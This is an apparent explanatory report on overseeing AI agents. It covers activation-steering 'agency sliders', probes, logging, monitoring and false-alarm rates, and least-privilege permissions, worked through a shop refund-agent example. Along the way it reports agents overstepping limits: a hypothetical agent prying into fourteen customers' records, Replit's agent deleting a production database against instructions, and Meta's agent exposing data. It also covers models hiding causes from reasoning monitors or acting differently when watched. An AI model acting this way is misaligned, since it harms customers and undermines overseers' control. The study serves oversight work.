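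Boddy and Joseph chose these dimensions because they recur in the literature on agency, and don't claim the set is complete. The earlier *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks* (2023) divided the concept differently. It assessed agency in dialogue, for example by whether a model designing a chair states a clear preference for blue, gives reasons for it and shows confidence in its choice. Persistence past obstacles rarely comes up in such conversations.

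Each dimension would get an "agency slider", which works on the model's internal activations. Write $h_\ell$ for the list of these numbers at layer $\ell$. The slider needs two probes trained on multi-step scenarios:

1. A reader probe estimates the dimension. A linear one computes a weighted sum, $r(h) = w \cdot h + b$, where training sets $w$ and $b$.
2. A control probe supplies a direction $v_{d,\ell}$ in activation space for dimension $d$. The developer applies it at the layers where it changes behaviour most on held-out tasks.
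3. Someone sets a target $s_d^\star$ between −1 and 1.
4. As the agent works, the software adds a multiple of the direction to the activations:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_d v_{d,\ell}$$

5. A feedback loop compares the reading with the target and adjusts $\alpha_d$ until they match.

A strength $\alpha_d$ of 1 shifts the reader's raw score by one standard deviation on a fixed set of calibration tasks. Suppose the refund agent scores 0.7 on independence, the shop wants 0.1, and one standard deviation is 0.3 on this scale. The loop would settle at $\alpha = -2$, because $0.7 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.1$. If the slider works, the agent should ask more questions before it refunds anyone. Boddy and Joseph compare this to a volume dial, and suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure could have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence.

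The method adapts a dashboard that Yida Chen and colleagues built in 2024. Their probes read a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social status, and users could change those estimates. Measuring user attributes is easier than measuring agency because a user's age has a true value and stays the same throughout a conversation, while an agent may be persistent about refunds but give up at once on a broken email server.

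### Four uses in regulation

Boddy and Joseph propose four uses for such a measure. Regulators could require tests before release, like crash tests for cars, to check whether a high-risk agent stays within its designated agency level under adversarial conditions. They could also set limits by domain, so that a very capable model would have to run with low agency in a hospital. Insurers could charge more for agents with high agency in sensitive settings, which would reward safer designs. Governments could set hard ceilings on agency, like emission standards, and prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a system that exceeds them.

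These uses need different amounts of precision. An insurer can use a noisy reading as long as it predicts claims, though nobody yet has the claims data to check. A hard ceiling needs much more precision, because a reading of 0.6 would have to mean the same thing in every company's model, even if the models' internals are quite different. Limits by domain fall in between, since a regulator could calibrate them for one kind of agent at a time.

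Some of these aims don't require reading activations. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) suggests using five autonomy levels to allocate liability, modelled on British law on self-driving vehicles. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest levels, and developers would bear more at the highest. Insurers would compensate victims quickly and then recover the money from the responsible party. This scheme only requires knowing who had control, which a court can largely establish from the software and the contract.

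### Agency apart from capability

Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and acknowledge that their approach "requires empirical validation". Other researchers' experiments are relevant to most of its premises, and they support the claim that agency is separate from capability fairly well.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They defined goal-directedness as

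$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average from acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the best average possible at the model's level of capability. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of several. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's average 17 cm, and a model that measured as carefully as it could would average 18 cm, then $\mathrm{GD} = 2/3$. To estimate that 18 cm, the researchers tested how accurately the model measured a block when it had nothing else to do, then simulated a model that always took that much care.

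All eight models tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger job. Goal-directedness also differed from skill. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when it had to plan the arrangement first. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across four tasks, which suggests a fairly general trait. The order was again similar, except for the Gemini models, in a separate test of persistence where a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up.

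Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model trained to be brief may skip measurements to serve that other goal, so a low score doesn't prove that it lacks goal-directedness. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and the experiment excluded reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's responses.

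Persistence also depends on the scaffold, the control software around the model. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents jobs with a quota, such as collecting a required number of valid items, and checked whether they stopped early. On one set of tasks, agents completed nothing with a standard scaffold, but 25% to 50% with one that tracked the outstanding work. Probing the model would not reveal much of this difference, because the persistence comes partly from a list that the scaffold keeps. A regulator who capped the model's persistence would also have to stop deployers from restoring it with ordinary code.

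There is less evidence on whether the three dimensions are separate from one another. When the payment system rejects a refund, an agent that finds another route without asking scores high on both independence and persistence, so training scenarios could easily teach both probes the same thing. If the directions overlap, moving the independence slider also changes the persistence reading:

$$\Delta r_{\text{persistence}} = \alpha_{\text{independence}} \, (w_{\text{persistence}} \cdot v_{\text{independence}})$$

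This holds when the reader works at the layer being steered. The feedback loops would then push against each other.

Rigidity, independence and persistence seem likely to overlap somewhat in an agent. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) derived activation directions for hundreds of characters, from consultants to ghosts, in three chat models. Between 4 and 19 underlying directions accounted for 70% of the variation among them, so characters with very different names shared much of their structure. The paper found a similarly compact space for 240 personality traits. Nobody has yet reported the equivalent test for rigidity, independence and persistence.

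Persistence may also need to be divided into kinds. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists six, including the ability to resume a task, memory of past events and permissions that outlast the original request. Most of these concern what a system retains rather than how hard it pursues a goal. An inspector told that an agent is "persistent" should ask which kind is meant, since a refund agent that keeps its payment credentials overnight is a different problem from one that keeps trying after being refused.

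### Readings and later behaviour

To be useful, a reading must predict what an agent will do many steps later. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, built on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, had to navigate a grid with walls. Before it moved, they tried to read from its activations how it represented the locations of things on the grid and what it would do.

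A linear probe identified the contents of the squares with 39.1% accuracy on 11-by-11 grids, while a small neural network reached 75.7%. This gap matters because the sliders depend on linear probes, although a broad disposition could be easier for a linear probe to detect than the contents of a grid. Another probe predicted the agent's next action 66.5% of the time. The best probe predicted all of the next five actions correctly in only 7.3% of cases. That is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but not much use to someone supervising a run of a hundred steps.

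Readings also depended on when they were taken. After the agent had reasoned about its move, its next action was easier to decode, but the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%. A slider would need a rule for when to take readings, because those taken before and after reasoning might not be comparable.

Probes are better at predicting the near future of a conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Projecting the activations from just before a reply onto one of these vectors predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait.

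Lu and colleagues measured a model's position on their Assistant Axis during one reply, then asked it harmful questions on the next turn. The axis is the average difference between a model's activations when it answers as the usual assistant and when it plays other characters. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. For example, the angel and demon characters were about equally far from the usual assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

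In the same study, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis. If agency readings also depend on the latest message, a refund agent's score would partly reflect the last complaint it read, and a certificate based on calm test complaints might not hold for an angry customer. Averaging over many situations would help with certification, but not with a loop that has to correct the agent in real time.

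Boddy and Joseph argue that probes are harder to deceive than tests of outputs, since a scheming agent could manipulate what it writes. That may be true of a probe that only observes. Once a feedback loop controls the reading, however, the reading is weaker evidence. With a linear reader at the layer being steered,

$$r(h + \alpha v) = r(h) + \alpha \, (w \cdot v)$$

so unless $w \cdot v$ is zero, the loop can reach any target by arithmetic, whatever the agent then does. The dial would show 0.1 even if the agent still never asked a question. Choosing layers by their effect on behaviour, as Boddy and Joseph propose, makes this less likely at the time of calibration. A deployer would still have to keep counting how often the agent asks.

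### What steering changes

Adding a direction to a model's activations, known as activation steering, clearly can change behaviour. Lu and colleagues used a variant called activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau, 0)$$

This leaves the activations unchanged if their projection on the Assistant Axis is at least $\tau$, and otherwise raises the projection to $\tau$. With the best settings, it cut harmful replies to prompts designed to change the model's persona by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The result probably looks slightly better than it should, because Lu and colleagues chose those settings using the same kinds of test, but it is still the most encouraging evidence for the sliders.

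Capping has an advantage over a slider because it acts only when a model moves outside its normal range. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026), which applies steering to teams of agents, warns that constant steering may disturb behaviour that needed no correction. Strong steering can also have unintended effects. When Lu and colleagues pushed models far from the assistant end of the axis, some began to write mystical, theatrical prose. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links steering to emergent misalignment, in which a narrow change to a model makes it behave badly in unrelated ways.

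A feedback rule can limit such damage. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which steers agents to reuse procedures they have learned, picks the largest strength that keeps the model's predictions close to normal:

$$\alpha^* = \max\{\alpha \in \mathcal{A} : D_{KL}(P \parallel P_\alpha) \le \epsilon\}$$

Here $P$ and $P_\alpha$ are the model's probabilities for the next piece of text without and with steering, $D_{KL}$ measures how much they differ, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that difference. Boddy and Joseph's loop has no such limit and keeps steering until the reading reaches its target. A developer could add the limit to the loop, but some targets would then be out of reach.

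A developer may be able to read something at one layer but not change it by intervening there alone. When Arghal and colleagues edited their agent's activations to represent the goal or the agent on a different square, the agent's choice of action changed only if they edited every layer at once. Lu and colleagues likewise had to cap activations at several layers together, 8 of 64 in one model and 16 of 80 in another.

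Boddy and Joseph expect their calibration to make a slider's settings "stable across models and deployments". The most direct test of that idea so far is discouraging. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered small open-weight models towards or away from refusing requests, first in ordinary chat and then inside an agent scaffold with dummy tools. The table gives the steering strength needed for half the full effect. The units differ between models, so only the last column can be compared across them.

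| Model | Aim | In chat | In an agent | Agent as share of chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | More refusals | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | More refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Fewer refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | More refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fewer refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |

A developer who calibrated Qwen2.5-7B in chat could therefore use nearly three times the strength needed in an agent, while doing the same with Llama-3.1-8B would give slightly too little. The Llama result is less certain because it is not statistically significant in one of Pinto's alternative analyses. The chat and agent prompts also differed slightly.

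Boddy and Joseph base their units on the reader's score rather than raw strength, and their loop adjusts itself. This would help only if the score tracks behaviour equally well in chat and in agents. Pinto reports that the added direction reached the final layer at similar strength in both settings, with ratios of 0.83 to 1.16 across three model families. A reader might therefore give similar scores in both settings even though the agent behaved differently.

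*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) finds that an agent's scaffold prompt creates a strong tendency to call tools, which requests for analysis then suppress. An independence probe trained in one scaffold could therefore partly measure this tendency.

A feedback loop would handle one of Pinto's cases particularly badly. As steering towards refusal grew stronger, OLMo-2-7B's response in the agent rose almost to its maximum at a strength of 30, then fell to zero at 43 as the model's output became incoherent. The loop would respond to the weakening effect by increasing the steering, when it should reduce it.

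Pinto's experiments study refusal rather than agency, and they use small models. A fair test of the proposal would steer an agent's independence at several strengths while the agent runs in its real scaffold. At each strength, testers would measure how often the agent asks before acting, how many tasks it completes and whether its persistence also changes. For the refund agent, a few hundred complaints with missing details would be enough to start.

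### Who can reach the activations

Arghal and colleagues, Lu and colleagues and Pinto all worked with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A shop that uses a closed model through its provider's interface receives text and tool calls, but no activations. It couldn't train a probe or move a slider unless the provider offered one. A regulator would need the provider to run the measurement or give inspectors access to run it themselves. A provider that trains its own probe on its own scenarios also has some freedom to choose what a score of 0.6 means.

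Open weights solve the access problem, but anyone who can install a steering control can also remove it, because steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A hard ceiling on agency enforced this way would bind only people who were willing to comply. Boddy and Joseph also want ceilings on how much agency developers build into a model. Those would require a reliable way to measure agency, but no steering control.

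Behavioural tests don't require access to activations, so Everitt and colleagues could compare closed models from three companies. A regulator could test the refund agent in a similar way by making the payment tool reject a refund and counting how often the agent asks for help, gives up or looks for a workaround. An agent that recognised the test could behave better than usual, and this problem led Boddy and Joseph to look inside the model. However, the prying run would probably look unremarkable on all three of their dimensions, because the agent pursued the goal it was given and met no obstacle. It could have opened fourteen customers' records even with every slider turned down.

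## Logging and monitoring agents in use

An organisation that can't read its model's activations can still record what its agent does and check each step as it happens. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan, summarises a 2024 paper that proposes three measures. An agent identifier shows a bank, website or other party that it is dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring checks actions while the agent works, so that a person or program can pause a suspicious one. Activity logs store inputs and outputs for later review, because people sometimes recognise a harm only long after it happened.

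Chan assigns logging and monitoring to the company that runs the agent for its users, since that company usually has access to everything that goes in and out. This works well when one company supplies the model, the software and the tools. But many business agents depend on several companies, each of which holds only part of the record.

### What a usable record contains

A record of a run is usable if someone who wasn't there can work out what the agent did, why, and on whose authority. For the £38 kettle refund, that takes six things:

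- the inputs, meaning the complaint, the refund policy and any other instructions in the prompt
- each tool call with its parameters, such as the order number and the sum
- the result of each call, including errors
- the reasoning text that the model produced between calls
- the identity of the agent, including the versions of its model, prompt and tools
- the authority for each action, meaning who asked for it and which rule allowed it

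*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes ten principles for managing agents. Under the principle of auditability, developers should log an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outcomes and reasoning, including plans it rejected. Deployers should protect the logs so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.

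Logs often omit what authorised an agent's action because developers mostly keep traces for debugging. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted it or who can retract it. A developer can reproduce a crash without those facts, but a customer who disputes a charge needs them.

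### Where the record of one refund breaks

Suppose the shop bought its refund agent from a software company. The agent runs on the shop's servers, uses a model hosted by a separate provider, and pays refunds through a payment company.

| Company | What it can record | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, responses and the full reasoning | Anything in the shop's systems that the prompts leave out |
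| Agent developer | The scaffold's code and version | The runs, unless the shop shares its traces |
| Shop (deployer) | The complaint, the policy, tool calls and results | The full reasoning |
| Payment company (tool owner) | The sum, the account, the time and the shop's credential | The complaint, and whether a person or an agent asked |

The customer logs in to complain, so the shop knows who wants the refund. The scaffold then sends the complaint and the policy to the model. The first gap in the shop's logs can occur here, because the provider may return only a summary of the model's reasoning, as happens in Codex. Next, the scaffold uses its own credential to read the order and the customer's record. This leaves a second gap, because the database logs that the refund agent opened a record but not whose complaint it was handling.

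When a shop's agent requests a £38 refund, the payment company can later prove that the request was made with the shop's credential. But if the agent paid three £38 refunds that minute, matching this one to a particular run of the agent may take guesswork. And if the shop has since edited its refund policy, nobody can be sure which wording the model received unless the log kept a copy.

A shared run number would close some of these gaps. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* says its Agent SDK passes such a number, called a trace identifier, to the shell commands an agent runs, so records from those programs can join the same trace. For the refund, the payment company would also have to accept and store the number. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests arranging the joined records as a path of decisions, much as engineers already follow one web request through many servers.

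### What practitioners told NIST

Similar gaps came up when NIST consulted people who monitor AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) reports on three workshops from April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The participants included staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. The report divides monitoring into six categories.

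| Category | Question | An obstacle that came up |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few trustworthy answers to check outputs against |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Little knowledge of who the users are |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
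| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harms spread thinly over thousands of people |

A lack of standards affects all six. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure and what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. Scattered logs are a particular problem for groups of agents, because communication delays make it impossible to capture every agent's state at the same instant. Rao and colleagues also found that agent identifiers are neither standardised nor mature, which makes unexpected activity hard to trace.

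The report collects opinions, so it can't show how common each problem is, and it covers deployed AI in general, not just agents. The workshops also took place well before most of today's agents appeared. But scattered data was still a complaint more than a year later, when Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, called for a common format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed.

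### What tracing tools record by default

Many deployers will keep only what their tools record by default. Anthropic's toolkit exports no traces until a developer enables the export. The traces then contain durations, model names, tool names and usually token counts (a measure of how much text the model handled), but none of the content that the agent reads or writes. Developers can use separate settings to add the prompts, the parameters of tool calls and their full inputs and outputs.

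At the basic setting, the shop would struggle to tell the clean run from the prying run, since both use the same tools in the same order. The prying run would have a higher token count, because fourteen customers' records contain more text than one, but somebody would have to notice the difference and guess the reason.

Even the fullest setting, which exports entire conversations, leaves out the model's extended reasoning. The toolkit also sends traces in batches, every five seconds by default, so if something kills the process, the unsent traces are lost, and they could easily be the ones an investigator most wants.

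OpenAI's equivalent toolkit, by contrast, records model outputs, tool calls and handoffs between agents by default, according to *Tracing* in its documentation. The record includes sensitive data unless a developer excludes it. Tracing is unavailable, however, to organisations whose agreement with OpenAI bars it from retaining any of their data. An organisation that accepts the defaults could therefore have a detailed record or none, depending on which toolkit it uses.

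OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, might eventually make these records more consistent. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the name of the operation and of the model's provider, though it warns that the provider's name may be wrong when one company hosts another's model. An agent's identifier and version are required only where they apply or are available. Messages, including the parameters and results of tool calls, are optional because they are likely to contain personal data. The fields for creating and invoking an agent do not include who authorised it. The standard is still changing, and OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page shows that the relevant fields have moved to a separate project. *AgentTrace* (2026) proposes a format that would cover an agent's reasoning and context as well as its operations.

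Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, tried to reconstruct decisions from the trace formats of six systems. Five came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, LangChain and OpenAI, and the sixth was the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The table shows how many of the systems' examples contained each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Full | Partial | Missing or unreadable |
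|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Identity of the operator | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits of the agent's authority | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy behind the action | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| State after the action | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model's reasoning | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In this small pilot, one person analysed one hand-made example per system using his own software, and a live deployment may record more or less than an example does. Still, the pattern fits a real case from July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database despite instructions not to make such changes. From the public record, Solozobov could recover the action and the operator, but not the policy behind the deletion, the agent's reasoning or the limits of its authority.

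*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that saved snapshots of an agent's state are not, in general, enough to faithfully reconstruct why it acted. Better storage may therefore not help, and anyone who wants that explanation has to capture it during the run.

### Proving who an agent acts for

An identifier solves part of the problem of authority. In one of Chan's examples, the company that runs an agent sends the bank a unique number with each transaction, perhaps with proof that the agent meets certain security standards. The bank can then refuse the agent, take extra care or keep the number for an investigation.

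Under the principle of traceable identity, Casper and Mindermann add credentials that cover a limited task, expire after a set time and are tied to one agent. They recommend explicit "on-behalf-of" delegation, in which the agent proves who it is, who authorised it and what it is authorised to do. If an agent logs in as the customer instead, its actions will appear in every log as the customer's.

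When a shop uses an agent to handle customers' complaints, the logs may by default attribute the complaints to the shop rather than to the customers. Anthropic's toolkit takes the identity it attaches to each event from the credential used to pay for the model, so complaints from ten thousand customers all appear under one name. A developer can add the customer's identity to each request, but has to remember to do so.

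OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests cryptographically, so a website can verify where they came from and detect impostors. But a valid signature on a refund request wouldn't show that any customer had complained. A main agent can also create several helpers for a minute's work and then delete them, so giving each one a permanent credential is impractical. The log therefore has to preserve the link from each helper to whoever authorised the main agent.

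None of this binds people who run agents on their own hardware, as Chan acknowledges. Cloud companies could watch for worrying uses of their machines, and a bank could refuse any agent without a valid signature. Requiring signatures could reduce competition, however, because services might accept only agents from a few approved companies and leave users with no other choice.

### What developers disclose

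*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents, using public information as of December 2025. Ten gave detailed action traces with visible reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed tool traces, and twelve offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when a user reached a limit. Users of some of these agents could read reasoning on screen, whereas Solozobov found none in his stored examples, so what a product displays doesn't reliably indicate what its developer's toolkit stores.

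The people and websites that an agent interacts with get less information about it. For 21 of the agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Seven agents had published, stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

Staufer and colleagues also looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as test results and safeguards, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Information was missing most often for business agents, the category a shop would probably buy from, at 66% of entries, compared with 44% for chat products. The platform and its customer often build these business agents together, but the platform can't anticipate every use and the customer can't inspect the model.

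The index is based on documentation, and its researchers didn't test the agents. A company may keep excellent logs without publishing anything about them. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A shop that wants to know what an agent records before buying it will often have to ask the company and get the answer written into the contract.

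### Logs as a privacy risk

A complete log of the prying run would contain the names, addresses and purchase histories of thirteen people who had nothing to do with the kettle. Anyone at the shop or the software company who opened the log to investigate the intrusion would also invade those people's privacy. Logs can also expose employees' work and stored passwords, and Casper and Mindermann cite Google's warning that attackers may target the logs.

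Chan suggests collecting less, for instance by recording that an agent used a tool but not the inputs and outputs. This may be enough to count how many agents use a bank's services. For the refund agent, it would remove the evidence of prying along with the personal data. *Agent-Native Applications* lists redaction, limits on retention and summaries as other options. A sensible summary here would keep the search term, the number of records and their reference numbers, but not their contents. The shop could then see that the agent had opened fourteen records, and could look up whose they were if it needed to tell those people.

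Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could identify its user even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing. They also report that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing logs, which makes it harder to reconstruct the refund from their separate records.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each person only the evidence they need. An engineer might see tool calls with the names removed, while an investigator gets the full record of one disputed run. The people whose accounts an agent changes also need a record, but the study found several systems that had detailed technical traces and no equivalent for them. OpenAI has proposed a ledger that would let users check an agent's actions afterwards. For the kettle refund, it might have three lines: order read, £38 refunded, email sent.

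### Reading actions and reading reasoning

How quickly a monitor raises an alarm can matter as much as whether it does. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

An action monitor examines tool calls, their parameters and their results. In the prying run, a simple rule could raise an alarm whenever a search returns more than one customer. A language model could also judge whether the complaint gave any reason to search by surname. A reasoning monitor examines a model's chain of thought, the text it generates before it acts. If the text includes a plan to open every record with the right surname, the monitor can hold the search before it runs. The text might also help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate shortcut, since both can lead to the same tool call.

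Monitoring a model's reasoning text is useful only to the extent that the text reflects what drives the model. The text is itself an output, and it may not mention every cause of an action. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who saw "promising early signs" in this kind of monitoring but wanted more work on how to build and use the monitors. They also cite concerns that models may behave differently when they detect oversight. Zheng and colleagues' probes found failing steps that the models did not name, although that experiment examined final answers rather than reasoning. These are reasons for caution, but they don't show how often harmless-looking text precedes a harmful act.

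A tester could measure part of this by changing one factor at a time. The shop might submit the same complaint twice, once from a customer who spends a lot and once from a customer who doesn't. If the agent refunds only the big spender, but its reasoning discusses nothing except the crack in the kettle, the text has left out a cause. Over many such pairs, the tester could estimate

$$P(\text{the text mentions the factor} \mid \text{the factor changed the action})$$

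Without a figure like this for the model in use, an alarming passage is a good reason to look closer, but an innocent-looking one is weak evidence that the action was fine.

The shop may receive no reasoning text, or just a summary, so the provider is often the only company that can run a full reasoning monitor. But the provider may not know what the shop's staff consider a legitimate search. Rao and colleagues also quote a prediction that developers may have to accept slightly weaker models or more expensive computation, a "monitorability tax", to keep the reasoning text informative.

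### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful steps are rare. Suppose 100 steps in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps. Over those million steps, it raises 99 correct alarms and $0.01 \times 999{,}900 = 9{,}999$ false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of steps is harmful, the monitor catches a share $r$ of those, and it flags a share $f$ of harmless steps, then

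$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

The table shows what happens in a million steps as the monitor changes.

| Harmful steps caught | Harmless steps flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

When a monitor watches agents in use, its false-alarm rate matters far more than its catch rate, because false alarms determine how much work the monitor creates. A developer who advertises only that a monitor catches 99% of harmful steps has not disclosed its false-alarm rate.

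The shop's agent handles 10,000 complaints a day, each taking about nine steps. If harm is as rare as in the example, the first monitor in the table would raise roughly 900 alarms a day, nine of them real. Checking them at two minutes each would take 30 hours of work a day, not counting the effect of reviewer fatigue. Monitoring only the four tool calls in each run, where the agent affects the outside world, would cut the checking time by more than half.

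False alarms also accumulate over a run. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a nine-step refund has a 9% chance of at least one, and a 100-step run has a 63% chance. A monitor that pauses the agent at every alarm would interrupt most long runs unnecessarily.

If a second monitor with the same accuracy re-examines the 10,100 flagged steps and makes its mistakes independently, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. That independence is hard to achieve, because two language models that read the same text may well misjudge the same harmless steps. If the second monitor repeated half of the first's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms would remain.

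The shop would also find it hard to confirm from live traffic that the monitor catches 99% of harmful steps. The roughly 990,000 steps that the monitor passed would include only one harmful step, so checking 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The shop could plant harmful steps in a copy of its systems and count how many the monitor catches. But planted errors are often easier to spot than natural ones, as the work on failure attribution found, so the measured catch rate would probably be too high.

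### What monitoring costs

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical for a bank that uses agents to sign up clients. Live checks also require more computation. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which detect policy violations in a model's outputs, at first increased computation by 23%. Anthropic later reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and the more intensive analysis only on the small part that looked risky.

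The arithmetic of such a system is simple. If the light check costs $c_1$, the expensive one would cost $c_2$ on all traffic, and the light check passes on a share $q$, the total is

$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

Assuming the heavier analysis would still add 23% overhead if applied to all traffic, a total overhead of 1% means it examines at most about 4% of traffic, even if the light check adds none. Harmful outputs that the light check misses never reach the heavier analysis. If the light check catches 95% of harmful outputs and the heavier analysis catches 99% of those it receives, together they catch 94%.

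The 1% figure may not apply to agents. A classifier can often recognise a forbidden output from the text alone, but a monitor judging whether an agent needed fourteen records to handle a refund has to examine the complaint, the available tools and the results. Participants in NIST's workshops said long agent tasks were particularly expensive. Google DeepMind, which published a plan in June 2026 for monitoring its internal agents, also expects increasingly costly measures, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

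They recommend matching the effort to the risk, with heavier monitoring for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings. They also point to network security, where companies sometimes record only one packet of data in a thousand. Sampling would let the shop estimate common behaviour, such as how many records the agent usually opens per refund, but it would probably miss rare harm. If 100 steps in a million are harmful, a random sample of one step in a thousand has less than a 10% chance of including any of them.

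Some critics would rather limit what agents can do than watch them do it. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that limits work only against failures that somebody has predicted. Both sides have a point, and it is fairly clear where the shop should use each approach. It already knows about the surname searches, so it should switch to the rebuilt record tool, which takes fewer resources than examining every search. It can then focus its monitoring on the actions it still has to allow, such as refunds, where the same tool call can be right for one complaint and wrong for another.

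## Permissions, interruption and reversal of actions

A shop can control a single action by preventing it, stopping the agent before it acts, or undoing the action afterwards. The rebuilt record tool is an example of prevention because it returns only the record attached to the order in question.

### Least privilege

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, under which each user or program should have only the access it needs for its task. Schneider points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that an operating system can apply this principle only roughly, because it works with general objects such as files. Rules written in the application's terms, such as orders and refunds, can separate needed from unneeded actions more precisely.

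*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle to agents at five levels. The last column gives an example of each for the refund agent.

| Level | What it limits | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | No tool for changing prices |
| Invocation | Whether this step needs the tool | No refund before the agent has read the order |
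| Argument | The object, recipient or amount | £38, to the customer who complained |
| Data | How much a tool returns | Name and email address, but no purchase history |
| Delegation | What a helper agent inherits | A helper that drafts emails can't issue refunds |

In the prying run, the agent used a tool it was meant to have. Limits at the first two levels would still have let it open fourteen customers' records. A limit on the search term or on the data returned would have prevented this.

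Casper and Mindermann recommend that permissions change with the agent's current task. The refund agent would lose access to the kettle customer's record once the case closed. They also recommend isolating the agent from the rest of the machine. OpenAI's Codex, for example, runs with network access off by default and can edit files only in its workspace. Anthropic argues that an agent needs both file and network restrictions, because it could use a gap in one to get around the other.

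A task doesn't always have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services, and found that 30% to 33% of the Microsoft tasks and 3% of the Google tasks had several minimal sets, which always authorised different operations. The refund agent might be able to find a delivery address with permission to read either all orders or all customer profiles. Neither permission includes the other, so someone at the shop has to decide which exposure is worse.

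### One rule, one call

A rule at the argument level can be very short. This one limits each refund to the value of the order and to the customer in the open case:

```
before refund(order, customer, amount):
    if customer is not open_case.customer:   block
    if order.customer is not customer:       block
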